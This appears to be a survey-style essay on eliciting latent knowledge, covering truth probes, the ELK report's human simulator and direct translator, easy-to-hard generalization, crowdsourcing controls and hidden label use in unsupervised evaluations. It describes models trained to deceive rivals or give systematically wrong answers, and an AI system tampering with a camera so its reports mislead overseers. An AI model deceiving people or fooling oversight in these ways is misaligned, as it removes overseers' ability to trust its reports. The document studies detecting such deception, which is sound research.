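The problem in the table's last row is easy to overlook because labeling only questions with secure answers seems careful. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this situation perfect aliasing, meaning that two labelings agree on every training example. In his experiment, a language model's prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the value and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true value and the answer the game calls for are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be measuring either.

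Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example from one class gets a higher score than a random example from the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed probe gives 0. For a model trained to deceive rivals, probes trained on ally trials averaged 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the activations still contained information about the truth.

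Training on agreeing labels can also turn out well, but the labels don't determine whether it will. In another of his tests, two probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so those trials couldn't show which probe would do better on rival trials. On the same set of rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The gain from adding rival trials may be overstated. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and because the prompt stated the secret value, they may have been detecting a stored copy of it.

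### The human simulator and the direct translator

The best-known account of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose videos look good. Some sequences would tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. To predict the video correctly, the system must account for the tampering, so the network contains information about it even though the video looks fine.

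Christiano and his co-authors want to train an extra component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply training answers for simple cases they fully understand. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases:

- The *direct translator* converts the system's own information about the vault into an answer.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

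The human simulator produces the human-belief labeling, so it is right whenever people would be right and fails in exactly the cases where someone would need the reporter. If the training answers contain any human mistakes, the simulator fits those answers better than the translator does. If they contain none, both fit perfectly, and the result depends on which one the training procedure favors.

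Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on the case with no mistakes, which they consider the more fundamental obstacle. In an appendix, they consider how many mistakes a training procedure could tolerate if it already favored the direct translator. They suggest that the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000 if training takes 10,000 examples, and around one in a billion or lower if it takes a billion.

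The risk of shared mistakes is a reason to prefer methods that need few labels. If careful checking reduces the rate of these mistakes to 1 in 1,000 labels, a set of ten labels has a 99% chance of being entirely correct, while a set of 10,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance.

The appendix also proposes ways to reduce the damage from mistakes. One is to penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. A third is to find the labels with an unusually large effect on the trained reporter, then recheck or discard them.

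Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that training on human answers could produce a human simulator, but experiments are needed to estimate how often this would happen.

### Probes that follow a character's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* tested CCS and two simpler methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. For each setting, the researchers trained 50 probes per method that differed only in their random starting point.

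They first added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each film review prompt. All three methods had predicted fairly well whether a review was positive, but with the extra word their accuracy fell to 50%. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes separated the prompts by the random word instead.

The researchers then replaced the random word with the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes predicted her stated opinion accurately, and their outputs depended little on the review. This does not prove that the probes had found a representation of her beliefs, because a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

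Their next experiment avoided that problem and comes closest to using easy anchors. The task was to identify the topic of a short text. In the prompt, Alice answered several examples correctly but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers chose each probe's sign using only the other topics, where Alice's answers were correct.

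Nearly all the CCS probes did well on those other topics, but almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer on companies. Anchors from the other topics couldn't have been used to identify which probes would fail this way. The failure is not inevitable, since PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer about companies. Still, the activations of all the texts formed separate clusters by both topic and Alice's answer.

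One response, which the researchers attribute to Burns, is that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. They doubt that the list would be short, because predicting internet text requires tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is consistent enough to satisfy a method like CCS. By the earlier formula for choosing among partitions, though, the length of the list matters less than whether the labels are correct where the candidates disagree.

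More recent work suggests that labels can keep a probe from tracking a character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on 1,600 labeled statements, then had models play historical figures and tested falsehoods that each figure would have believed. For example, Darwin's contemporaries accepted that an invisible ether carries light. Training a 70-billion-parameter model to play the figures raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

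Other kinds of training had a larger effect. A more thorough character training method raised the scores by 0.12. Narrow training on harmful examples, which can make a model misbehave well beyond those examples, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

So a supervised probe can be mostly unaffected by what a character believes. But Sturgeon and colleagues tested only falsehoods that people now recognize as false. Truth and present-day belief match in every case, so the experiment can't show which of the two the probes track.

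### From easy questions to hard ones

If people can reliably label only easy questions, they may still be able to train a model on those and rely on the result for hard ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*, and in ordinary tests it works well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training examples a model gets from easy ones:

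(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

All three accuracies are for hard questions. Across four sets of questions, from third-grade science to college-level mathematics and physics, the result was usually between 70% and 100%. Some of these tests used only eight or ten labeled examples in a prompt.

Hase and colleagues also found that easy examples can be the better choice when hard examples are more often mislabeled. They cite a finding that people with or studying for PhDs get as many as 40% of some specialized physics problems wrong. But the benefit of easy examples may start to shrink when the gap in difficulty is very large.

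These tests use hard questions with known answers. They don't distinguish a model that gives the right answer from one that gives the answer an expert would give, because the experts who wrote the questions also supplied the answers.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test in which the two kinds of answer differ, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

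In the most demanding test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on Alice's correct answers and tested in her own prompts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the difference between them. Without the change in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

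CCS recovered 54% when Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easy questions and used her labels to set the sign. Training it on every question, which an unsupervised method makes possible, lowered that to 15%, even with correct labels for the sign. The extra data included Bob's prompts, so a likely explanation is that CCS learned some other difference between the examples. Restricting the unlabeled data to questions people can trust therefore worked better than using all of it.

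Probes on the network's middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking whatever the model was about to output. Both kinds could look equally good on Alice's questions.

This is encouraging evidence that easy, correct anchors can lead to a probe that stays accurate where answers are wrong. But the mistakes were artificial: the researchers added them in a short round of training and marked each one with Bob's name, while the same model learned the correct answers under Alice's. A misconception that appears in most of a model's training text has no such mark and may be much harder to separate from the truth.

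### Three stress tests

Canavan and colleagues tested whether the good results would hold on less convenient data. They compared prompting, several unsupervised probes, and probes trained on easy labels. The easy labels were almost certainly correct, because they came from statements about which of two numbers is larger.

Some methods combined the two approaches. One trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard, unlabeled examples plus a supervised loss for the easy ones. The unsupervised part was meant to find the prominent concepts in the hard data, and the easy labels to rule out those unrelated to truth. Other methods averaged the scores of 128 or 256 probes. Some weighted each probe by its performance on the easy questions, and others by its agreement with the other probes.

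The researchers tested three kinds of difficulty: features more prominent than the truth, training sets with few or no examples of one class, and questions with no correct answer. The table summarizes the results.

| Test | What most methods did | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Math solutions, with a professor's opinion in the prompt | Lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy | A few lost less |
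| Math solutions with odd punctuation | Stayed within 5 points | A few changed more |
| Math solutions in an unusual tense | Stayed within 2 points | A few changed more |
| Facts in political statements (LIAR) | Followed political leaning | Averages of PCA probes |
| Sexually explicit comments (Civil Comments) | Followed toxicity at least about as much | Prompting with the model's own labels |
| Malicious commands, after training on 99% or 100% safe ones | AUROC of 0.75 or less | Easy labels with the larger model (0.87) |
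| Math mixed with political opinions | Were about as confident on opinions as on math | None |

The first test is closest to the problem of human belief. Each question came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt attributed one of their answers, chosen at random, to a professor. The professor's opinion therefore gave no information about which solution was correct, but many predictions still shifted toward it. Odd punctuation and tense had much less effect, probably because these features are less prominent inside the model.

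The earlier finding that most methods picked up political stance on the political statements also holds for those that used easy labels. A probe trained to recognize true comparisons of numbers still matched political leaning more closely than the facts, even though its training data had no political content. This is probably because many directions in the network can separate true comparisons from false ones, and some of them also respond to politics in political text. Labels on number comparisons can't rule out those directions. Adding the CCS loss did not fix this, perhaps because a direction that tracks political leaning can satisfy that loss as easily as one that tracks truth.

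In the comments task, the question in the prompt was sometimes whether a comment was toxic and sometimes whether it was sexually explicit. The methods tended to detect toxicity either way.

Surprisingly, CCS and PCA probes trained only on incorrect math solutions did at least as well as those trained on a balanced set. Probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse. On the malicious commands, training on number comparisons worked well with a 70-billion-parameter model. Because this training used no commands, the mix of safe and malicious ones did not affect the score. The same approach scored only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

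The political opinions in the last test had no correct answer, so a good method would have given them middling scores. Several methods that were accurate on math scored these opinions just as confidently. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that one prompting method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

No method did well on every test, and the methods that did well changed with almost every test. For example, averages of PCA probes resisted political leaning but not toxicity. Someone with a new dataset would not know which method to trust without labels from that dataset. The researchers could see the failures only because they had the correct answers. On questions nobody can answer, people could keep mistaking a probe for political leaning for a truth probe indefinitely.

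The study was limited to fairly small models and did not test methods that retrain the model, such as ICM followed by fine-tuning. Canavan and colleagues also note that mixing math with political opinions is unrealistic, and that some methods simply learned to tell the two sources apart.

### Labels that separate truth from belief

Questions with reliable answers are good anchors for determining the sign of the labeling. But choosing between the true labeling and the one that matches what people believe requires questions that people would get wrong but whose correct answers someone can establish.

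Later events supply some of these. Before a clinical trial ends, for instance, most doctors may expect the wrong drug to do better.

The person testing the probe has to leave the outcome out of the prompt. If the result was widely known when the model was trained, people may now believe it too, so the anchor separates truth only from what people believed earlier. If the result came later, the model may have had no way to work out the answer, and a wrong prediction is weak evidence about whether the probe tracks the truth. The best cases are questions that the model had enough evidence to answer correctly but people would still have got wrong. Questions that events settle quickly may also differ from the ones that matter most, such as whether a long-term plan is safe.

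Looking for known mistakes directly is more efficient. If the true and human-belief labelings are the only candidates, one verified answer to a question that people get wrong is enough to choose between them. Jayabahu's rival trials worked this way because the two possible labels differed on them. If nobody knows in advance which cases to check, an anomaly detector may help find them. Mallen and colleagues fitted one using only Alice's easy questions, and with the best probes it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95.

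Christiano and colleagues describe a limit to using cases where observers are known to be mistaken. Suppose a person secretly tricks the vault's camera and then labels the case correctly. Other people watching the video would be fooled, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer gives the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, gives the right one. That reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

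Giving people AI assistants would let them label harder cases, but the reporter could then simulate a person with an assistant. Each improvement in the labels rules out a less informed set of beliefs but leaves a better informed set that could also explain the labels. Known misconceptions can separate the truth from popular belief, but not from the best current expert opinion, because someone has already corrected them.

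A probe that matches the best experts would still be very useful to everyone else, and would fail only on questions that no expert could answer correctly.

### Control questions

Companies that pay many people to label data often include control questions, whose answers they already know, to measure how reliable each person is. In 2013, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many are enough when people estimate quantities such as prices. In their simplest model,

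answer = true value + the person's bias + random noise

Without control questions, nobody can determine the biases, because the answers would be exactly the same if every true value were $5 higher and every person's bias $5 lower. Knowing the true value for a control question removes this ambiguity.

The best number of control questions depends on how people use them. The simpler method estimates each person's bias from the control questions alone and then corrects the other answers. If each person answers ℓ questions, *k* of them controls, and each of the other questions gets *r* answers, the average squared error is

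(σ²/*r*)(1 + 1/*k*)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. More controls make the second factor smaller but leave fewer answers for the questions of interest, which lowers *r*. The best balance is roughly the square root of ℓ, or nine controls if each person answers 100 questions.

The other method estimates the biases and the true values together from all the answers. It needs only about ℓ/√n control questions, where ℓ is the number of answers per person and n is the number of target questions. With 10,000 target questions and 100 answers per person, that is one control question.

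This very small number depends on the model being right. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues gave the simulated people biases but analyzed their answers with a model that assumed no biases and so treated systematic errors as random. The method that uses all the answers then needed almost half of them to be controls, and it still did worse than the simpler method.

Their real data show that both situations occur. When 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, every one of them guessed too low on average, so averaging more students would not have removed the error. But 386 people who predicted the results of American football games showed no shared bias. (Even there, the "true" answers were the forecasts of professional bookmakers and not the final scores.)

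Control questions can measure the mistakes people make on similar questions, but they need known answers too. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that people typically use crowdsourcing where ground truth is hard to obtain. Control questions are also hardest to write in those cases.

Common practice can also remove the most useful controls. *SemStyle* (2018), which presents a system that writes image captions, used control questions to screen the people rating its output. It revised or removed controls that raters consistently got wrong, and added questions on which all three raters had agreed. That is sensible for judging captions, where a question that everyone gets "wrong" is probably a bad question. With factual questions, the same practice would gradually leave only controls for which the common belief is true, and the measured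 error rate would fall without anyone becoming more accurate.

If we know that people are wrong about 10% of true-or-false questions, we can work out how many anchors we need to determine the sign, but we can't tell from the error rate alone which questions they get wrong.

### How much a few audited labels reduce the dependence on people

Defenders of unsupervised methods can reply that a small dependence on human judgment is much better than a large one. Orienting a probe that is 71% accurate takes 15 anchors. If three experts each spent a day checking each anchor, that would take 45 expert-days. Checking 10,000 training labels the same way would take 30,000 expert-days, or about 120 years of work for one person.

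Mistaken labels have less influence when they only set the sign than when they train the model. If people are systematically wrong about 10% of questions, a training set of 10,000 labels contains about 1,000 examples that train the model to repeat their mistakes. Among 15 anchors, one or two will probably be wrong, but they don't affect any of the answers unless they change the majority.

This reply is sound if three conditions hold. The method must have fixed the partition before anyone uses the labels. The group that contains the true statements for the easy questions must also contain them for the hard ones, which was not the case for almost half of the CCS probes in the experiment with Alice and the companies. And people must be right about most of the anchor questions, which is easy to arrange by choosing simple ones.

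The reply is much weaker if the labels also help to choose the partition, the layer of the network or the training method. Few labels may still be needed, but all the useful information comes from the questions that people tend to get wrong, and experts who share a mistake would confirm it in an audit. If nobody can verify the answers to those questions, a larger auditing budget doesn't help.

Mallen and colleagues also argue that such a probe can be useful without being more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose people and a probe are each wrong about 10% of true-or-false questions, independently of each other. Their answers would differ on 18% of the questions, and checking those would uncover 90% of the human mistakes. If the probe had learned the human-belief labeling instead, its answers would always match people's, and comparing them would uncover none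 of the mistakes.

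## Counting the labels hidden in a method called unsupervised

A method that trains without labels can still depend on them. Researchers choose a layer, a random seed, a prompt and when to stop training. If they choose by comparing accuracies, they are using labels, and the method may not reach its published accuracy on a new task that has none.

### The audit list

For each choice behind a result, a reader can ask how many options there were and whether researchers used labels to choose between them. In the table, hyperparameters are settings people choose before training, such as how fast a network learns.

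| Choice | A way to make it without test labels | Most bits if test labels decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a probe | A few separate anchors | 1 |
| Names of ten clusters | A few separate anchors | 21.8 |
| One of 32 layers | Fix it in advance | 5 |
| One of 10 random seeds | Take the lowest unsupervised loss | 3.3 |
| One of 9 prompts | Average over all nine | 3.2 |
| One of 1,000 hyperparameter settings | Use a label-free score | 10 |
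| One of 256 stopping times | Fix it in advance | 8 |
| Filtering or balancing the data | Use the data as they come | Depends on the rule |

Choosing among *m* options uses at most log₂ *m* bits of information from the labels. When researchers make several choices, the bits add up. For example, choosing one of 32 layers and one of 10 seeds means choosing among 320 combinations, which uses at most about 8.3 bits. The actual number is lower if one option is so far ahead that almost any set of labels would lead to the same choice.

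The count has to include options the researchers would have taken if the data had looked different. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) describes an analyst with data on 2,000 genes and three possible measures of weight change. He looks at some plots, settles on one measure, drops half the genes and reports the strongest of the remaining 1,000 correlations. He could have ended up with any of 6,000 correlations (2,000 genes times three measures), so his selection can carry up to 12.6 bits, rather than the 10 bits we would get by counting only the final 1,000.

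The label information used in filtering is harder to count. Someone has to know the labels to balance a dataset, and a method can then benefit from the balance. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, then adjusted their prompting baseline to give each answer half the time, which raised its accuracy by about 5 points. If 80% of the statements had been true, the same adjustment would have made at least 30% of the answers wrong. Knowing how many of 400 statements are true provides at most 8.6 bits. Knowing that every math problem comes with one right and one wrong solution provides up to one bit per problem, but only to a method that compares the two solutions. Shrivastava and colleagues did not allow that comparison at test time, because a real user might have only one solution to judge.

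### How much these choices can raise a score

Suppose a labeling consists of coin flips. Its accuracy on *n* test items averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). A researcher who reports the better of accuracy and one minus accuracy never reports less than 50%. A normally distributed quantity is on average about 0.8 standard deviations away from its mean, so the reported score averages about

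0.5 + 0.4/√*n*

or 54% on 100 items and 52% on 400.

This bias nearly disappears when the partition is even modestly better than chance. On 100 items, a partition with a true agreement rate of 55% scores 55.8% on average, and one with a rate of 60% scores 60.1%, because the wrong sign rarely agrees with more labels than the right one.

Russo and Zou prove a general limit on how much a choice can inflate a result. For accuracy on *n* test items, if the choice uses *B* bits, the average inflation is at most

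√(*B* ln 2 / (2*n*)) ≈ 0.59√(*B*/*n*)

The next table gives the average score when every probe is guessing and the researcher reports the best result.

| What test labels decide | Bits | 100 items | 400 items | 10,000 items | Limit for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sign | 1 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 50.4% | 55.9% |
| Sign and one of 32 layers | 6 | 61.7% | 55.9% | 51.2% | 64.4% |
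| Sign, one of 32 layers and one of 10 seeds | 9.3 | 65.4% | 57.8% | 51.6% | 68.0% |

The averages hold only if the probes guess independently. Probes on neighboring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so real inflation is usually smaller. Even so, the calculation adds to the doubts about the CCS probe for the Alpaca task. The best of 32 independent guessers would average about 53.8% on that test set, while the probe scored 53%.

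The choice of layer, unlike the choice of sign, can inflate the score of a good probe. If 32 probes are all truly 70% accurate and make independent mistakes, the best of them will score about 79% on 100 test items.

Choosing on separate data removes this inflation, because Russo and Zou's limit on it is zero when the choice is independent of the test data. Mallen and colleagues chose the sign and the layer using labeled questions from the setting where they had trained the probe, then tested the probe in a different setting. They picked the earliest layer whose lead over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's lead.

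A paper that uses separate labels to choose its layer can report an accurate score, but it can't claim that the method would have found that layer without labels.

### Why the sign is usually harmless

The number of bits needed to make a choice does not show how much that choice affects the answers. Choosing between a probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks popular belief also takes only one bit.

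Using labels to choose the sign is safer because both signs give the same partition. Different layers, seeds and prompts can produce different partitions, so using labels to choose among them carries the risk described earlier, that labels containing shared human mistakes will favor a probe that repeats them.

The sign needs more scrutiny when a paper chooses it separately for each task. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on half of the tasks and 20% of the time on the other half. Its average score is 80% if the paper chooses a sign for each task, but 50% if it uses one sign for all of them.

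Using labels to choose a probe's sign, which takes one bit, can also make an untrained probe look good. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested CCS probes with their random starting weights. On some easy datasets, they averaged 75% accuracy after Roger picked the better sign for each probe. A larger test set would not reduce this figure, because many directions in the activations correlate with the right answer, some positively and some negatively. The fair baseline for a trained probe on such a dataset is therefore the accuracy of an untrained probe scored the same way, not 50%.

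Burns agreed about the comparison but noted that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth. Mallen and colleagues later included a baseline of ten million random probes. They used easy questions to set each probe's sign, then tested the probe on hard questions.

Roger also found at least 20 orthogonal directions that classified statements with similar accuracy. He argued that finding the direction that represents a model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, since combinations of these directions often work too. Burns replied that directions that classify statements the same way are equivalent for his purposes.

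Accuracy alone can't settle this disagreement. On one model, removing the direction that CCS had found lowered the accuracy of the next probe only from 92% to 91%. Two probes with those accuracies could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 17% of statements. The choice between them hardly matters at 1%, but at 17% they have no errors in common, so the choice determines which statements the method gets wrong.

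### Auditing the original CCS results

By this count, the main results of Burns and colleagues depend very little on labels. They used the last layer by default, and they used the unsupervised loss to choose the training run and which half of a two-part network to probe. They averaged the results over 8 to 13 prompts per dataset. They used labels to balance the classes and to set the sign, which took one bit per test set.

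CCS's four-point lead over the adjusted prompting baseline is an average over prompts. Accuracy varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for the baseline. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of nine prompts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Picking the best prompt for each method would then have given about 76% for both, erasing CCS's lead.

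Canavan and colleagues used test labels to set the direction of their unsupervised probes, and they chose the layer where CCS did best on ordinary math problems. This help would be a bigger problem if the methods had succeeded. Most of them failed their tests even with it, which makes the failures more convincing.

### The standard clustering score

Papers on clustering usually report a score called clustering accuracy, or ACC. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) gives a typical recipe. It sorts 2,048 items into as many clusters as there are classes and counts how many items each cluster shares with each class. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one naming with the most matches:

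ACC = (1/*n*) × the largest possible value of Σⱼ *C*(*j*, π(*j*))

Here *C*(*j*, *k*) is the number of items in cluster *j* that belong to class *k*, and the naming π gives each cluster a different class.

With two clusters, the score is the higher of accuracy and one minus accuracy. With ten, the labels are used to pick the best of 3.6 million ways to name the clusters. Even so, random clusters on 1,000 items would average at most about 15%, compared with 10% if the names were fixed in advance.

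The score measures the partition well, but it overstates the accuracy someone with a few labels would achieve. It uses every test label to find the best naming for those items, while a person with a few anchors may name some clusters wrongly or have no anchors for others. For example, ten equal, pure clusters have an ACC of 100%, but naming them from ten random anchors would label only about 65% of the items correctly.

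*Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* also reports two scores that don't require naming the clusters. Normalized mutual information measures how much an item's cluster reveals about its class. The adjusted Rand index measures whether pairs of items that share a cluster also share a class, with a correction for chance. Both still need the test labels, so a researcher who tunes a method on either one is using supervision.

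### Tuning on more labels than the method trains on

Semi-supervised learning had a larger version of this problem. To test a method, researchers would take a fully labeled dataset, hide most of the training labels and report the accuracy the method reached with the remaining labels. But they often kept the entire validation set, the labeled examples used to choose hyperparameters.

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* how large the labeled sets used for tuning were. Many papers reported models trained on 1,000 labels from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and tuned on about 7,000 more. In practice, someone with 8,000 labels would have trained on most of them.

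A smaller validation set would often have been too noisy to choose between methods. Oliver and colleagues calculated that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labeled examples. The five methods they tested on SVHN had error rates between 5.35% and 7.62%. On a validation set of 100 images, a tenth the size of the training set, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of more than two points from random variation. They drew ten validation sets of this size and could not reliably tell the methods apart, even when comparing them on the same images.

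They also gave every method, including a baseline that used only the labeled images, the same 1,000 tuning trials. An earlier paper had reported that adding unlabeled images cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36%. With equal tuning, the same method cut it only from 20.26% to 16.37%. The two papers used different networks, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. (The 1,000 trials could also have used more than 10 bits, because the search program chose new settings in light of earlier scores.)

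More recent evaluations try to choose settings without labels. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* ranks each setting on seven label-free scores and picks the one with the best average rank. It uses seven because earlier research found that no single score was reliable in every case. With settings chosen this way, training on the labeled images alone often did as well as the semi-supervised methods on average over 12 tests, despite the gains on aerial photographs described earlier.

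Saha, Krotov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep Clustering with Associative Memories* that tuning a clustering method on ACC or similar label-based scores brings supervision into a task that is supposed to have none. They add that many papers leave it unclear how they avoided this. Their main results use the silhouette score, which is high when items are close to their own cluster and far from the others. They still set the number of clusters to the true number of classes, and they report the best label-based score they found for each method in a separate table.

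Tuning without labels may pick a worse setting. In an example from *An Introductory Survey to Autoencoder-based Deep Clustering* (2025), the setting with the highest ACC had neither the best silhouette score nor the lowest reconstruction error. The survey also warns that the silhouette score means less when it is based on distances in a space that a network has learned. So when a paper reports only the highest ACC, a user without labels might never reach that result.

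The same applies to choosing when to stop, which is why Shrivastava and colleagues considered it unfair to report the peak accuracy ICM reached before it collapsed in their rerun.

### What a paper should report

Researchers who test an unsupervised method on a labeled benchmark can easily simulate a user with only a few anchors. They draw *n* labeled examples at random, use them to orient the partition, measure accuracy on the remaining examples, and repeat this many times. For a probe with an agreement rate of 71.2%, the average for CCS, the expected results are:

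| Anchors | Wrong orientation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 64.9% |
| 15 | 4.0% | 69.5% |
| All test labels | Almost never | 71.2% |

The 64.9% average alone is misleading, because no user of this probe would see an accuracy near it. With five anchors, about 85% of users would get 71.2% and the rest would get 28.8%.

A paper should therefore report:

- how many anchors it used, who or what supplied the answers, and whether they came from the same kind of question as the test
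- accuracy after orientation by *n* anchors, averaged over many random draws, for several values of *n*
- how often those draws gave the wrong orientation or, with several classes, a wrong naming
- every choice that anyone made with labels, including how they filtered the data, with the number of options and whether the labels came from the test set
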